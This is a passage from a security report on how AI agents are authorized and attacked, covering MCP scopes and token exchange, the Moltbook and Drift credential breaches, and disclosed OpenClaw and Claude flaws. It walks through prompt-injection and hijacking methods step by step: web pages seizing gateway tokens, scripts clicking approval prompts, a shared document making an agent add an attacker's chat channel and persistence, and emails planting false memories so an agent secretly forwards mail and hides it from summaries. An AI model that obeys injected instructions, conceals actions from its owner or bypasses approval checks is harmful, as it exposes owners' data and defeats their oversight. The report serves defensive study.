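The attack works only if the proxy uses one fixed client ID, the proxy lets programs register dynamically, the mail provider remembers consent in a cookie, and the proxy doesn't itself ask for consent to each program. The guidance removes the last condition. Before sending Ruth to the mail provider, the proxy must check whether she has approved this program. If she hasn't, it must show her a page with the program's name, the scopes and the redirect address. A proxy that accepts metadata documents from any domain seems to need the same page, because an attacker can publish one of these documents too.

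### Who is calling, and whose instruction it was

The consent page works because the proxy can tell the two programs apart by their client IDs. A server has no similar way to detect prompt injection. If the hidden paragraph in the request for a quotation makes Ruth's agent change the bank details on her invoices, the call can pass every check on the program, the audience and the scope, because a valid token identifies the caller but not the source of the instruction.

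Dissanayaka, who defends the MCP rules in detail, concedes that a valid grant doesn't show that "the agent should have wanted it". Ruth consents once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls she didn't anticipate.

Scopes can limit the harm from an injection. An MCP server should tell the client which scopes an operation requires, and the client should request only those. If the agent later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the client can send Ruth back to the consent page. This process is called step-up authorization. If Ruth had never allowed changes to the account, the agent would need her consent before it could follow the hidden paragraph and change the bank details.

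But the agent's permissions tend to grow. When a client requests more, the current rules tell it to include the scopes it requested before. If $S_{\text{old}}$ is that earlier set and $S_{\text{op}}$ the set that the new operation needs, the client asks for

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} \cup S_{\text{op}}.$$

Keeping the old scopes is practical, since dropping them would break other tasks. But if Ruth lets the agent change the bank details once, when she moves to another bank, it may still hold that scope months later while it reads a stranger's email. The rules don't require the client to give up the scope when the task ends.

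The consent page can tell Ruth that her agent wants permission to edit her account, but OAuth has no field for the email that prompted the request. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts standards for agents, reported on an event where Dissanayaka proposed that background agents send a push notification to the owner's phone before each sensitive action. This would tie approval to a particular action, but it still relies on the owner reading the notification carefully.

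### When one agent hands work to another

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard OpenID Connect, argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that agents should use delegated authority, with credentials that distinguish them from their users, and stop impersonating those users.

OAuth token exchange, an IETF standard with the number RFC 8693, provides one way to do this. A client presents a token that represents Ruth, along with one that represents the agent, and the authorization server issues a new token that names both. The contents might look like this:

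```json
{
  "aud": "https://invoices.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "ruths-assistant" }
}
```

Here `aud` is the audience, `sub` is the person whose authority the token carries, and `act` is the party using it. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Ruth, so the service can't detect that an agent is involved.

If the assistant gives a second agent the job of chasing late payments, another exchange can produce a token that names the second agent as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside as the previous one. An investigator could later reconstruct the chain, but the standard requires services to consider only the current actor when deciding whether to allow the call.

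The chain does not show what Ruth asked for or whether she approved each agent. She may have asked the assistant to send polite reminders to three clients, but the token records a scope such as sending invoices. Her request reaches the second agent only as text that the first agent wrote, perhaps after reading a hostile email. Ruth may never have approved the second agent, because the authorization server can allow the exchange under its own policy.

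Simpler ways of handing over work lose even more information about who is involved. If the assistant gives its own token to the second agent, the service can identify only the assistant. If the second agent uses its own credential, the service has nothing linking the request to Ruth.

The Model Context Protocol roadmap calls for sub-agents to get narrower authority than their parents. In set terms, if $S_k$ is what the agent at step $k$ may do, then

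$$S_{k+1} \subseteq S_k.$$

Token exchange can produce such a token but doesn't guarantee it, since the authorization server decides what to issue. Narrowing would protect Ruth if an injection took over the second agent while that agent could only read invoices. But the second agent's report enters the assistant's context, so an injected instruction in the report can reach an agent with wider permissions without any token being transferred.

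### Where agent identity work stands

MCP's maintainers made agent identity a priority in August 2026. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Roadmap* concedes that authorization is still built around a person who approves access in a browser, although more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud for somebody who isn't present. The plan is to assemble existing standards, a choice that API Evangelist (2026) praises as "refusing to invent". Besides token exchange, it has three main parts, which *AI Agent Trust & Governance* describes as being at different stages:

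- DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties a token to a private key that the client holds, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The IETF finished this standard in 2023, and its MCP version was in conformance testing in July 2026.
- Workload identity federation lets a cloud platform give a running program a short-lived, signed statement of its identity, in place of a pasted API key. The MCP proposal was still a draft in late August.
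- The identity assertion grant lets an employer's login system approve a connection without sending the employee to a consent page. The IETF text was a draft in its fourth version in May, while MCP's maintainers describe their extension based on it as stable. The draft bars a program from reusing the same assertion at later steps in a chain.

Parecki, who is working on the identity assertion grant, argues that a company's administrators should decide which programs can see its documents, and that otherwise employees face a huge number of consent pages. Central control also lets the company revoke access in one place. But employees may not notice a new connection, so a badly chosen policy could expose many people at once.

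None of the three would stop the change to Ruth's bank details. With DPoP, for example, her agent holds the private key and would use it for the injected call just as it would for any other call.

Government work is at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply identity standards to agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would adapt standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect and examine logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated authority to it. Such logs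 would show who was responsible for the agent, but would identify the attacker only if they also recorded what the agent had read.

The announcement from NIST (2026) also asked for comments on controls against prompt injection, so the agency doesn't treat identity as the whole problem. The proposal is a concept paper and imposes no requirements. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a November talk by one of the proposal's authors.

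### How many public servers require authentication

All of these protections depend on servers using them. The largest count comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which identified 7,973 live remote servers by May. Of these, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth and 2,312 (29%) used static tokens or API keys. The remaining 3,233 (about 41%) were in neither group, and the researchers report that many servers exposed their tools with no authentication.

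MCP permits open servers, and leaving a server open can be reasonable when it has little to protect, as with one that searches public documentation. But the researchers examined a random selection of the open servers and found that some could expose sensitive data.

*Exposed by Design* (2026), an August audit, found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The 380 include servers that required an API key or a static token, so not all of them were open to everyone. This audit and the earlier study examined different sets of servers, so the contrast with the earlier 30% doesn't show whether OAuth adoption rose or fell over the summer.

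In a wider pool of 640 servers, the auditors counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run operating system commands and required no credential. A stranger who can reach such a tool can call it directly, without prompt injection. But the count relies on the tools' names and descriptions, and some tools may run inside sandboxes where a stranger could do little harm.

The audit also shows that counting servers with some form of authentication can overstate how many are secure. Among the static-token servers that the auditors reported in security advisories, the token was often predictable or even empty.

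## Platform breaches that exposed agents' credentials

A platform can expose the credentials it issues or holds without anyone deceiving a language model, as happened in two breaches. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, gave each member a key, and within days anyone with a web browser could have read all the keys. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent for sales teams, to copy data from its customers' systems.

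### How an agent joined Moltbook

Moltbook resembles Reddit. Members post in topic communities, comment, vote and earn a reputation score called karma. Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, intended agents to use the site and people only to watch.

Suppose Ruth had wanted her agent to join Moltbook. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes the process. She would have sent the agent a link to an instruction file on Moltbook's website. The file was a skill, with commands for saving it and some companion files on her machine and then registering an account. Moltbook then generated an API key that let the agent start posting, according to *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), an article for the identity company Okta. Finally, the agent would have sent Ruth a claim link, and she would have posted on X to confirm that she owned the agent.

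The claim showed that someone with an X account vouched for the agent. It did not show that a language model wrote the agent's posts, because a person with a key could send posts directly. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional.

The skill also used OpenClaw's heartbeat timer. The agent was to add an item to its heartbeat checklist: if at least four hours had passed since its last visit, fetch a second file from Moltbook's website and follow it. Whoever controlled that file could give new instructions to every agent that kept the routine, without asking any owner again.

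This channel is more direct than prompt injection because the agent's own checklist told it to treat the file as instructions. On 30 January, a day before the breach became public, Willison warned that the arrangement depended on the site's owner staying honest and the site staying secure. The risk extended well beyond the forum because members also worked as personal assistants and coding agents elsewhere, as *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* notes.

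### The open database

The cloud security company Wiz found the flaw in Moltbook within minutes of browsing the site as an ordinary visitor. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service, and that the code that every visitor's browser downloaded contained a key to the database.

Supabase expects websites to publish that key, which normally does little more than identify the project. Row-level security is supposed to protect the data. It is a set of rules that the database applies to each request to decide which rows the requester may read or change. For example, a rule might let agents read only the private messages they sent or received. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key worked like an administrator's key.

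Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records. They included:

- API keys for about 1.5 million registered agents, along with the tokens used to claim ownership of them
- personal details of about 17,000 owners, including email addresses that Moltbook was supposed to keep private
- 29,631 more email addresses, from people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys

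An attacker with an agent's Moltbook key could post and send messages as that agent, but couldn't open its owner's mailbox. The private conversations posed a greater risk to accounts outside Moltbook, because an attacker who found an OpenAI key in one could use it at the account holder's expense.

The 1.5 million figure is a count of registrations, or about 88 agents per owner. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register, and Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz had his agent register a million accounts. If those accounts were already in the database when Wiz counted, the other 500,000 come to about 29 per owner. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) adds that Moltbook doesn't verify whether an account belongs to an autonomous agent. The number of leaked keys is therefore a poor estimate of how many working assistants with access to somebody's mail or files were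 at risk.

### The repairs

Wiz's timeline covers a little over three hours on the night of 31 January.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that anyone can read the agents' keys and owners' email addresses |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 00:13 | Moltbook closes the tables of private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
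| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks changes to posts |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the developer sign-ups |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

Moltbook responded quickly, but its first fix covered only part of the problem. Posts could still be edited for 75 minutes after Moltbook closed access to the table of keys. Wiz proved this by replacing the title and text of a live post with a harmless notice. Nagli of Wiz then couldn't restore the original because the third fix had taken effect by then.

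Somebody might have copied agents' keys before the database was closed, so Moltbook cancelled them all. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site was offline for about 44 hours and that every agent had to authenticate again afterwards.

The reset seems to have kept the most autonomous agents offline longest. Li treats irregular gaps between posts as a sign that a person is prompting the agent. By that measure, 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart showed signs of human prompting, compared with 36.9% overall. An agent running on a timer probably stayed disconnected until its owner noticed. The measure is indirect, since posts can be irregular for other reasons, such as an unreliable computer.

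The reset also applied only to Moltbook's own keys. If an agent had put an OpenAI key in a private message, its owner had to find out and cancel that key at OpenAI.

### Why write access was worse than the leak

Wiz considers letting attackers change posts far riskier than exposing data, because agents read the posts. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, notes that many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, with access to their owners' files, passwords and online services. An attacker could edit a post to include an injection for these agents to read, and so try to use privileges that no Moltbook key would give.

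Attackers did not need write access to post an injection, since anyone could already register an account and post one under a new name. With a stolen key, an attacker could also post as a well-known agent. Write access added the ability to alter any existing post across the whole site, including popular ones by trusted authors. Limiting an agent to reading authors with high karma would not have protected it from altered posts.

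Wiz showed that it could change posts, but doesn't report being able to change the file that agents fetched every four hours. Controlling that file would have given an attacker more power than changing posts.

Nobody knows how many agents would have obeyed an edited post, because Wiz's test edit contained no instructions. Roytburg writes that "potentially millions of agents" could have acted on such a post, but that is hard to reconcile with 17,000 owners and a million accounts that a researcher may have created. Wiz refers to thousands of agents reading the content, which is more plausible.

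Kirk recommends replacing agents' long-lived keys with narrow, short-lived access tokens issued by an intermediary. Okta sells identity management and stands to benefit from this advice, but any copied agent credentials would have expired much sooner under this system. The tokens wouldn't have protected the posts, because changing them required only the public database key.

### Independent discovery and what followed

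The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media broke the story on 31 January. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media examined the database and confirmed that the agents' keys were accessible.

In March 2026 Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs. New terms of use then made owners fully responsible for what their agents do. DigitalToday reports that the earlier terms had assigned responsibility for posts to the AI, and that owners still needed an X account to sign up.

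A later version of Li's paper describes Moltbook as having largely wound down by 6 February, but activity continued. The site reported about 2.4 million posts by 29 March. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a chatbot, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. To be useful, it has to connect to its customers' other systems, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep client records. It therefore held OAuth tokens for many organisations.

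Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a page of security notices, gives the attacker's route as established by Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated:

1. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept its code. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and searched for secrets.
2. The attacker got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran, and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.
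3. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used those tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

Salesloft's statements don't explain how the attacker first got into the GitHub account, and The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that this was still unknown.

The attacker's main aim was to find more credentials. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, reports that the attacker searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. According to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, some of these secrets were in support tickets. Clients of the affected companies had put their credentials in requests for help, much as some of Moltbook's members had put OpenAI keys in private messages. The theft could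 therefore spread to organisations that had never used Drift.

Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025, so the attacker had been active for 139 days before the exports from Salesforce began. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens 12 days later, on 20 August.

Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The software company Elastic had received no notice that the theft affected it, and its Salesforce records were untouched, but its own investigation found that the email connection had exposed one account.

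OAuth made the clean-up easier because Salesloft could invalidate the tokens centrally. For Drift connections that used API keys, it had to ask customers to cancel each key themselves at the connected service. Salesloft also took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

Neither Google nor Salesloft says in these reports how many organisations were affected, though Google refers to "numerous" Salesforce accounts. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025), a statement from one of the victims, puts the total at "hundreds of organizations". The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by September, which is a minimum because many victims may not have gone public. BeyondMachines (2025) puts the total above 700, but without a figure in Google's or Salesloft's report to confirm this, "hundreds" is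 the safest estimate.

### Attacks that bypass the model

Training a model to resist injection would not have prevented either breach. The Drift attacker used valid tokens to send requests straight to Salesforce, without going through the chatbot, so sandboxing Drift's code or requiring a person to approve its actions would have made no difference.

A thief with one stolen token can do only what its scope permits, while a successful injection can draw on $P$, the set of actions that all the agent's credentials allow. But the thief avoids the agent program's own checks. Narrow scopes limit the damage from both attacks.

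The platform that receives a token can also check which address the request comes from. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of internet addresses. Many of the attacker's requests came through Tor, a network that hides the source of traffic. A customer's systems would have refused those requests if they had accepted Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses.

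Drift's tokens gave immediate access to other companies' systems, whereas most of Moltbook's keys worked only on Moltbook. To get an owner's files, an attacker with one of those keys would still have had to manipulate the owner's agent, for example through an edited post. In both cases, owners depended on security decisions they couldn't inspect. A Moltbook user who had set up her own machine carefully could still have lost her agent's key because the platform's database was missing a rule.

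### How far two cases can be generalised

These two cases don't show how often platforms expose agents' credentials. Researchers examined Moltbook because it had suddenly become famous, and the Drift thefts affected too many large companies to go unreported. The same flaw in a small agent platform might never be reported. Wiz has repeatedly found exposed keys in applications that, like Moltbook, were written by AI from a person's instructions, but it doesn't compare them with applications written by people.

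*Keys on Doormats* (2026) gives better evidence of how common such leaks are. Its large, systematic scan of the web found 1,748 valid credentials for 14 popular services, which had been exposed for 12 months on average. This suggests that the problem is widespread and that owners are slow to notice it, but the figures aren't specific to agents. Scanning only for keys could also give a misleading result for a site like Moltbook, whose type of key is safe to publish if the database has proper rules.

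It is also unclear whether anyone copied Moltbook's data before the repairs. O'Reilly, Wiz and 404 Media all reached it within days of the launch, so it wasn't hard to find. Wiz deleted the data it had obtained, but its report includes no analysis of the database's access logs that could rule out earlier visits by others.

In the Drift breach, the attacker deleted the export jobs from Salesforce, but Google found that this didn't affect the logs, so customers could still check what had been taken. The logs didn't show what the attacker later did with stolen secrets, such as a password in a support ticket. When Help Net Security reported on the investigation, it was still unclear whether companies had warned their clients in time to prevent misuse of such secrets.

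## Disclosed flaws that let outsiders command an agent session

The attacker who stole Drift's tokens bypassed the agent, but in 2026 security researchers published many ways for an outsider to give orders in an agent session, mostly in OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude products. In some, the software mistakes the outsider for the owner, so the model receives the command as the owner's. In others, the agent reads the command in a document or email, and may save it in its notes and read it again later.

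These disclosures show that an attack worked on a certain version in a researcher's own set-up, but not how often it would work elsewhere or whether criminals used it. Most of the companies that publish them sell security products, so official records are a useful check. A serious flaw often gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

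### Web pages that reach the gateway

Suppose Ruth runs OpenClaw's gateway on her laptop and it accepts connections only from the laptop itself. She manages it from a control page in her browser, which stores a token that identifies her to the gateway as its owner. Until the end of January 2026, a stranger's web page could take over an agent like this. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes the steps:

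1. Ruth visits the stranger's page. It opens her control page in the background, with an addition to the web address that names the attacker's server as the gateway.
2. The control page saves the new gateway address, connects to it at once and sends the token.
3. The attacker can't use the token from outside, because the gateway accepts only local connections. But Ruth's browser is on the laptop, so a script on the attacker's page connects to the gateway from there and presents the token. Browsers restrict what a page on one site can do with another site, but for this type of connection, called a WebSocket, they leave the check to the receiving program. OpenClaw's gateway didn't check which site was calling.
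4. The script tells the gateway to stop asking for approval and to run commands directly on the laptop instead of in a container, a common kind of sandbox. It can then run any command.

The token also gave control over the sandbox's settings, so the last step did not require a flaw in the sandbox. The leak was hard to spot in the code because saving an address, connecting to it and sending a token are each harmless on their own. Analysis software from depthfirst found it by following the data through three files.

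GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 and lists all OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. The fix makes the control page ask the owner before connecting to a new gateway. In early February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted a working demonstration but no attacks, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026).

The fix stopped the control page from giving away the token, but other web pages could still connect to the gateway. In late February, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described a second attack, called ClawJacked, which worked against owners who protected the gateway with a password. The gateway limited how many wrong passwords a caller could try, but it exempted callers on the same machine, including scripts in Ruth's browser. A script could try hundreds of passwords a second. Once it had the right one, it registered itself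 as a trusted device, which the gateway approved without asking her. It could then give the agent orders, read the gateway's logs and run commands on other devices she had connected.

The danger depended on the password. At 500 guesses a second, a list of 100,000 common passwords takes

$$\frac{100{,}000}{500} = 200 \text{ seconds}.$$

GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) calls the flaw "serious, but conditional", because the attacker needs both a visit to a malicious page and a correct password guess. That assessment seems fair. A random password of 12 lower-case letters and digits has $36^{12}$ possibilities, or about $4.7 \times 10^{18}$, and trying them all would take about 300 million years, though many people choose passwords that are easy to guess.

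ClawJacked is separate from the control-page flaw, although both start with a malicious web page and end with control of a local gateway. It has its own number, CVE-2026-32025, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) credits a reporter whose username includes Oasis's name. NIST's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* lists versions before 2026.2.25 as affected and shows a severity score of 7.5, assigned by the security company VulnCheck. That score isn't directly comparable with the control-page flaw's because they come from different versions of the scoring system. An owner who had updated to version 2026.2.14 was safe from the control-page attack but still vulnerable to ClawJacked.

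### Names and clicks that a stranger can fake

OpenClaw users can give their agents orders over chat, and an allowlist of approved senders is supposed to keep other people from doing the same. Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each account a permanent ID and a display name that its user can change. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) shows that OpenClaw accepted a sender if either one matched the allowlist. If the list contained "ruth", anyone on the service could command the agent by changing their display name to "ruth".

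The Telegram version of this flaw could give someone access to an agent by accident. Telegram accounts have a permanent number and an optional username that the holder can give up. If Ruth approved a colleague by username and the colleague later gave it up, the next person to claim that username would get the colleague's access to her agent.

Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories with this cause, across chat services including Discord, Matrix and Google Chat. Each service had its own code, and the same mistake kept recurring. The developers had deliberately allowed approval by Telegram username and had written a test to confirm that it worked. The fix removed the comparison with names and reversed the test, which now confirms that OpenClaw blocks messages whose senders match only by username. OpenClaw also added a repair tool that replaces Telegram usernames in existing allowlists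 with permanent numeric IDs.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension that lets its model operate websites, could also take instructions from the wrong source. In late April 2026, LayerX disclosed a flaw it called ClaudeBleed, which let any script running on the claude.ai website give the extension instructions, including scripts that another extension had put there. An earlier flaw, which Koi found and Anthropic has patched, let any website send the extension prompts as if the user had written them.

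Anthropic responded to ClaudeBleed by restricting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. Clicking a certain button on claude.ai starts a task. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome didn't check, so Manifold Security found that another extension could create the button and click it.

Manifold rates the flaw 7.7 in the default mode, where the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, and 9.6 for users who have told Claude to act without asking. According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold reported the flaw in version 1.0.72 on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 in July and found the same code, and as of 14 July the flaw had no patch and no CVE number. Manifold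 proposes a one-line fix that rejects clicks made by scripts.

The restriction to nine tasks helped because the attacker could no longer choose the prompt's wording. The victim must also already have a hostile or compromised extension installed. The Hacker News article describes how an attacker starts a task, but not how they would collect what Claude reads.

Forged clicks were part of a wider problem with extensions. In September, after Claude for Chrome had left beta, the security company Forever Security showed that a single extension could hijack the assistants in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Anthropic's extension. Each assistant accepts commands from one trusted web page, and the attacking extension used common extension permissions to insert code into that page. Forever Security's comparison, in The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), lists reading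 local files among the attacker's gains for Chrome and Comet but not for Claude, where the attacker could only direct the agent. Google had fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft had fixed the Edge flaw in July.

Forever Security's next demonstration weakens the case for relying on approval prompts. Claude's Dispatch feature sends tasks from a user's phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from the claude.ai website. A script on that page asked Claude to install a software package. Claude questioned the unfamiliar package but agreed after a follow-up message in the user's name. Claude Desktop asked for approval, but the prompts appeared on the page that the script controlled, and the script checked every second for an "Allow" button and clicked it.

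The package only opened the calculator, though it could have stolen files. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that the attack still worked in early November and that the researchers know of no real cases. Anthropic told them in October that it would retire Dispatch, but according to its help page, existing users could still keep it. Weizman argues in *ThisBash Escape* that retiring Dispatch won't be enough, because other Claude features also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine. He has not yet published a test of those features.

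### A document that opened a new channel

An attacker can command an agent without faking an identity if the agent adds them to the list of people it obeys. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* demonstrated this in February 2026. In the scenario, an employee runs OpenClaw on a work computer with a model such as GPT-5.2. The employee gives it orders through Slack and has connected it to the company's Google documents, mail and calendars.

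The attacker creates a Telegram bot and shares a document with the employee. The document begins with ordinary business text and contains an injection further down. When the employee asks the agent to work with the document, the agent follows the injected instructions and changes its own settings to add the attacker's bot as a new chat channel, with the attacker's account on the allowlist. The attacker gets a message that the channel is working, and can then give the agent orders directly.

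Checking permanent IDs instead of display names wouldn't help, because the allowlisted ID is the attacker's own. The attacker no longer needs Slack or Google, so the employer can't see the new channel there.

In the demonstrations, the attacker had the agent send files to an outside server and then delete the originals. The attacker also had the agent create a scheduled Windows task that ran every two minutes and rewrote the agent's personality file to include an instruction to fetch new commands from the attacker's website. The attacker could then still control the agent through the website if the employee found and closed the Telegram channel. Finally, the agent installed a standard remote-control program, after which the attacker no longer needed the agent.

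OpenClaw was designed to perform each of these actions, and Zenity stresses that none relied on a software vulnerability. There is therefore no affected version or fix to list.

The demonstration shows what one successful injection can lead to, but not how often injections succeed. Zenity withholds the injected text and doesn't say how many attempts it made. It also asserts that changing the model wouldn't make much difference, but a researcher who tried to repeat attacks of this kind with a newer model found evidence against that.

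### Refused attacks that survived as memories

Patrick Walsh of the security company IronCore Labs began testing OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 in early April. The agent summarized a mailbox every hour, and Walsh sent it emails meant to make it forward private messages. Walsh writes in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* that many known injection methods failed, including false identities, foreign languages and poetry. The agent usually told its owner that the emails looked suspicious.

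Both the model and OpenClaw had improved since the winter. Walsh cites OpenAI figures in which the injection detection rate rose from 80% to 99.8% between model versions. OpenClaw also put tags around the text of each email, told the model to ignore instructions inside them, and removed anything in the email that imitated the tags. Walsh's failed attempts don't show whether the changes to the model or to OpenClaw mattered more.

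But parts of the attacks ended up in the agent's daily memory files. One note listed forwarding mail to the attacker's address as an unfinished task. The tags and warnings were gone, so in a later session the agent would read the note as its own record. Walsh calls this prompt laundering.

The daily notes weren't enough by themselves, because the hourly mail task didn't read them. It did read the long-term memory file, which every session loads. A background process called dreaming copies facts that recur in the daily notes into that file. Walsh therefore stopped sending commands and tried to establish a false fact through repetition, sending several emails over several days which claimed that the attacker's address was the owner's other, internal account. After the third email, the mail task itself wrote the claim into long-term memory and into a file of facts about the owner, without the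 dreaming process being involved.

Walsh could then send instructions from that address with little trickery. One email told the agent to change the mail-fetching script so that it forwarded every new message to the attacker, and to leave the attacker's emails out of its summaries. The agent did both without telling the owner.

Walsh had some advantages that a real attacker would lack. The agent's first attempts to send mail failed, and Walsh read its logs to work out why, then supplied exact technical instructions. Walsh also played the owner, who received several warnings about suspicious emails. Walsh found that the warnings gave a false sense of safety, because deleting each email felt sufficient but left the notes in place. Walsh reports that a false fact rarely needed more than four emails, but this is an impression from one set-up, not a measured success rate.

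Training a model to spot injections may not help much with such a claim, because people often have two email addresses. The claim contains nothing suspicious, and only the owner knows it is false.

Walsh recommends that summaries of untrusted text also carry an untrusted label. Let $\ell(x)$ be the level of trust in a text $x$. Then a note $m$ that the agent writes from texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ should have

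$$\ell(m) = \min_i \ell(x_i),$$

the trust level of its least trusted source. OpenClaw's memory broke this rule at each step. Following it would be costly, though. Ruth's agent reads strangers' mail in most of its sessions, so most of its memory would count as untrusted, including things Ruth told it herself if they were in the same note. Walsh concedes that keeping untrusted text out of memory altogether may not be feasible, and suggests that owners approve new memories before the agent can use them.

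Cleaning up after this attack is also hard. Even if Ruth found and deleted the false notes, the altered script would keep forwarding her mail. Walsh advises owners to track changes to the agent's files and to make as many of those files as possible read-only to the agent, though this makes the agent somewhat less convenient to use.

Walsh expects other agents with automatic memory to be vulnerable, but has tested only OpenClaw. *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, a Help Net Security interview, describes one related case, MemoryTrap, a method that put attacker-controlled material into the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The flaw has since been fixed.

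### A classification of 470 OpenClaw advisories

The best overview of OpenClaw's flaws is the study by Suwansathit and colleagues, which sorts 470 security advisories that appeared between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the system where each flaw lies.

| Layer | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | Admit owners and devices, and carry their requests | 121 | 25.7% |
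| Chat channels | Receive messages and check senders | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command rules | Decide which system commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | Turn the model's output into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Separates the agent's code from the machine | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Bring in other people's add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model context | Holds the text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
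| Operating system | Provides files, programs and the network | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | Runs the language model | 2 | 0.4% |
| Agent-to-agent messages | Pass work between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

A second classification sorts the layers by the stage of an attack at which each is useful, from getting content into the system to doing the final damage. Five of the six stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers added the sixth, context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model believes so that it makes harmful tool calls without breaking any rule.

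The table's counts are a poor guide to which risks are greatest. The model's context accounts for only 2.3% of the advisories, but OpenClaw doesn't count injection alone as a vulnerability, and both Zenity's attack and Walsh's relied on injection alone. The counts also reflect where researchers chose to look. Between the study's February snapshot and April, advisories for the chat channels rose from 35 to 119, more likely because people examined more of the code than because the code got three times worse.

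Several bugs in OpenClaw's command rules came from one wrong assumption, that it could judge whether a command was safe by examining its text. The operating system may interpret the same text differently. For example, OpenClaw blocked a dangerous option of a sorting program by its full name, but the program also accepts shortened option names, so an agent could use the blocked option by leaving off the last few letters. OpenClaw patched this and two other bypasses within three days in February, each with a separate fix.

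### How moderate flaws combine

A severity score describes one flaw in isolation. Suwansathit and colleagues trace an attack through several flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together give an outsider control of the owner's machine:

1. One of the agent's tools let the model specify which gateway to connect to. An attacker who can influence the model has it name the attacker's server.
2. OpenClaw connects to that server and sends the gateway token as part of the greeting.
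3. The attacker uses the token to connect to the real gateway as an operator. The gateway lets anyone who can request commands also edit the list of approved commands, so the attacker adds a program of their own.
4. The next time the agent runs a command, it can run the attacker's program without asking anyone.

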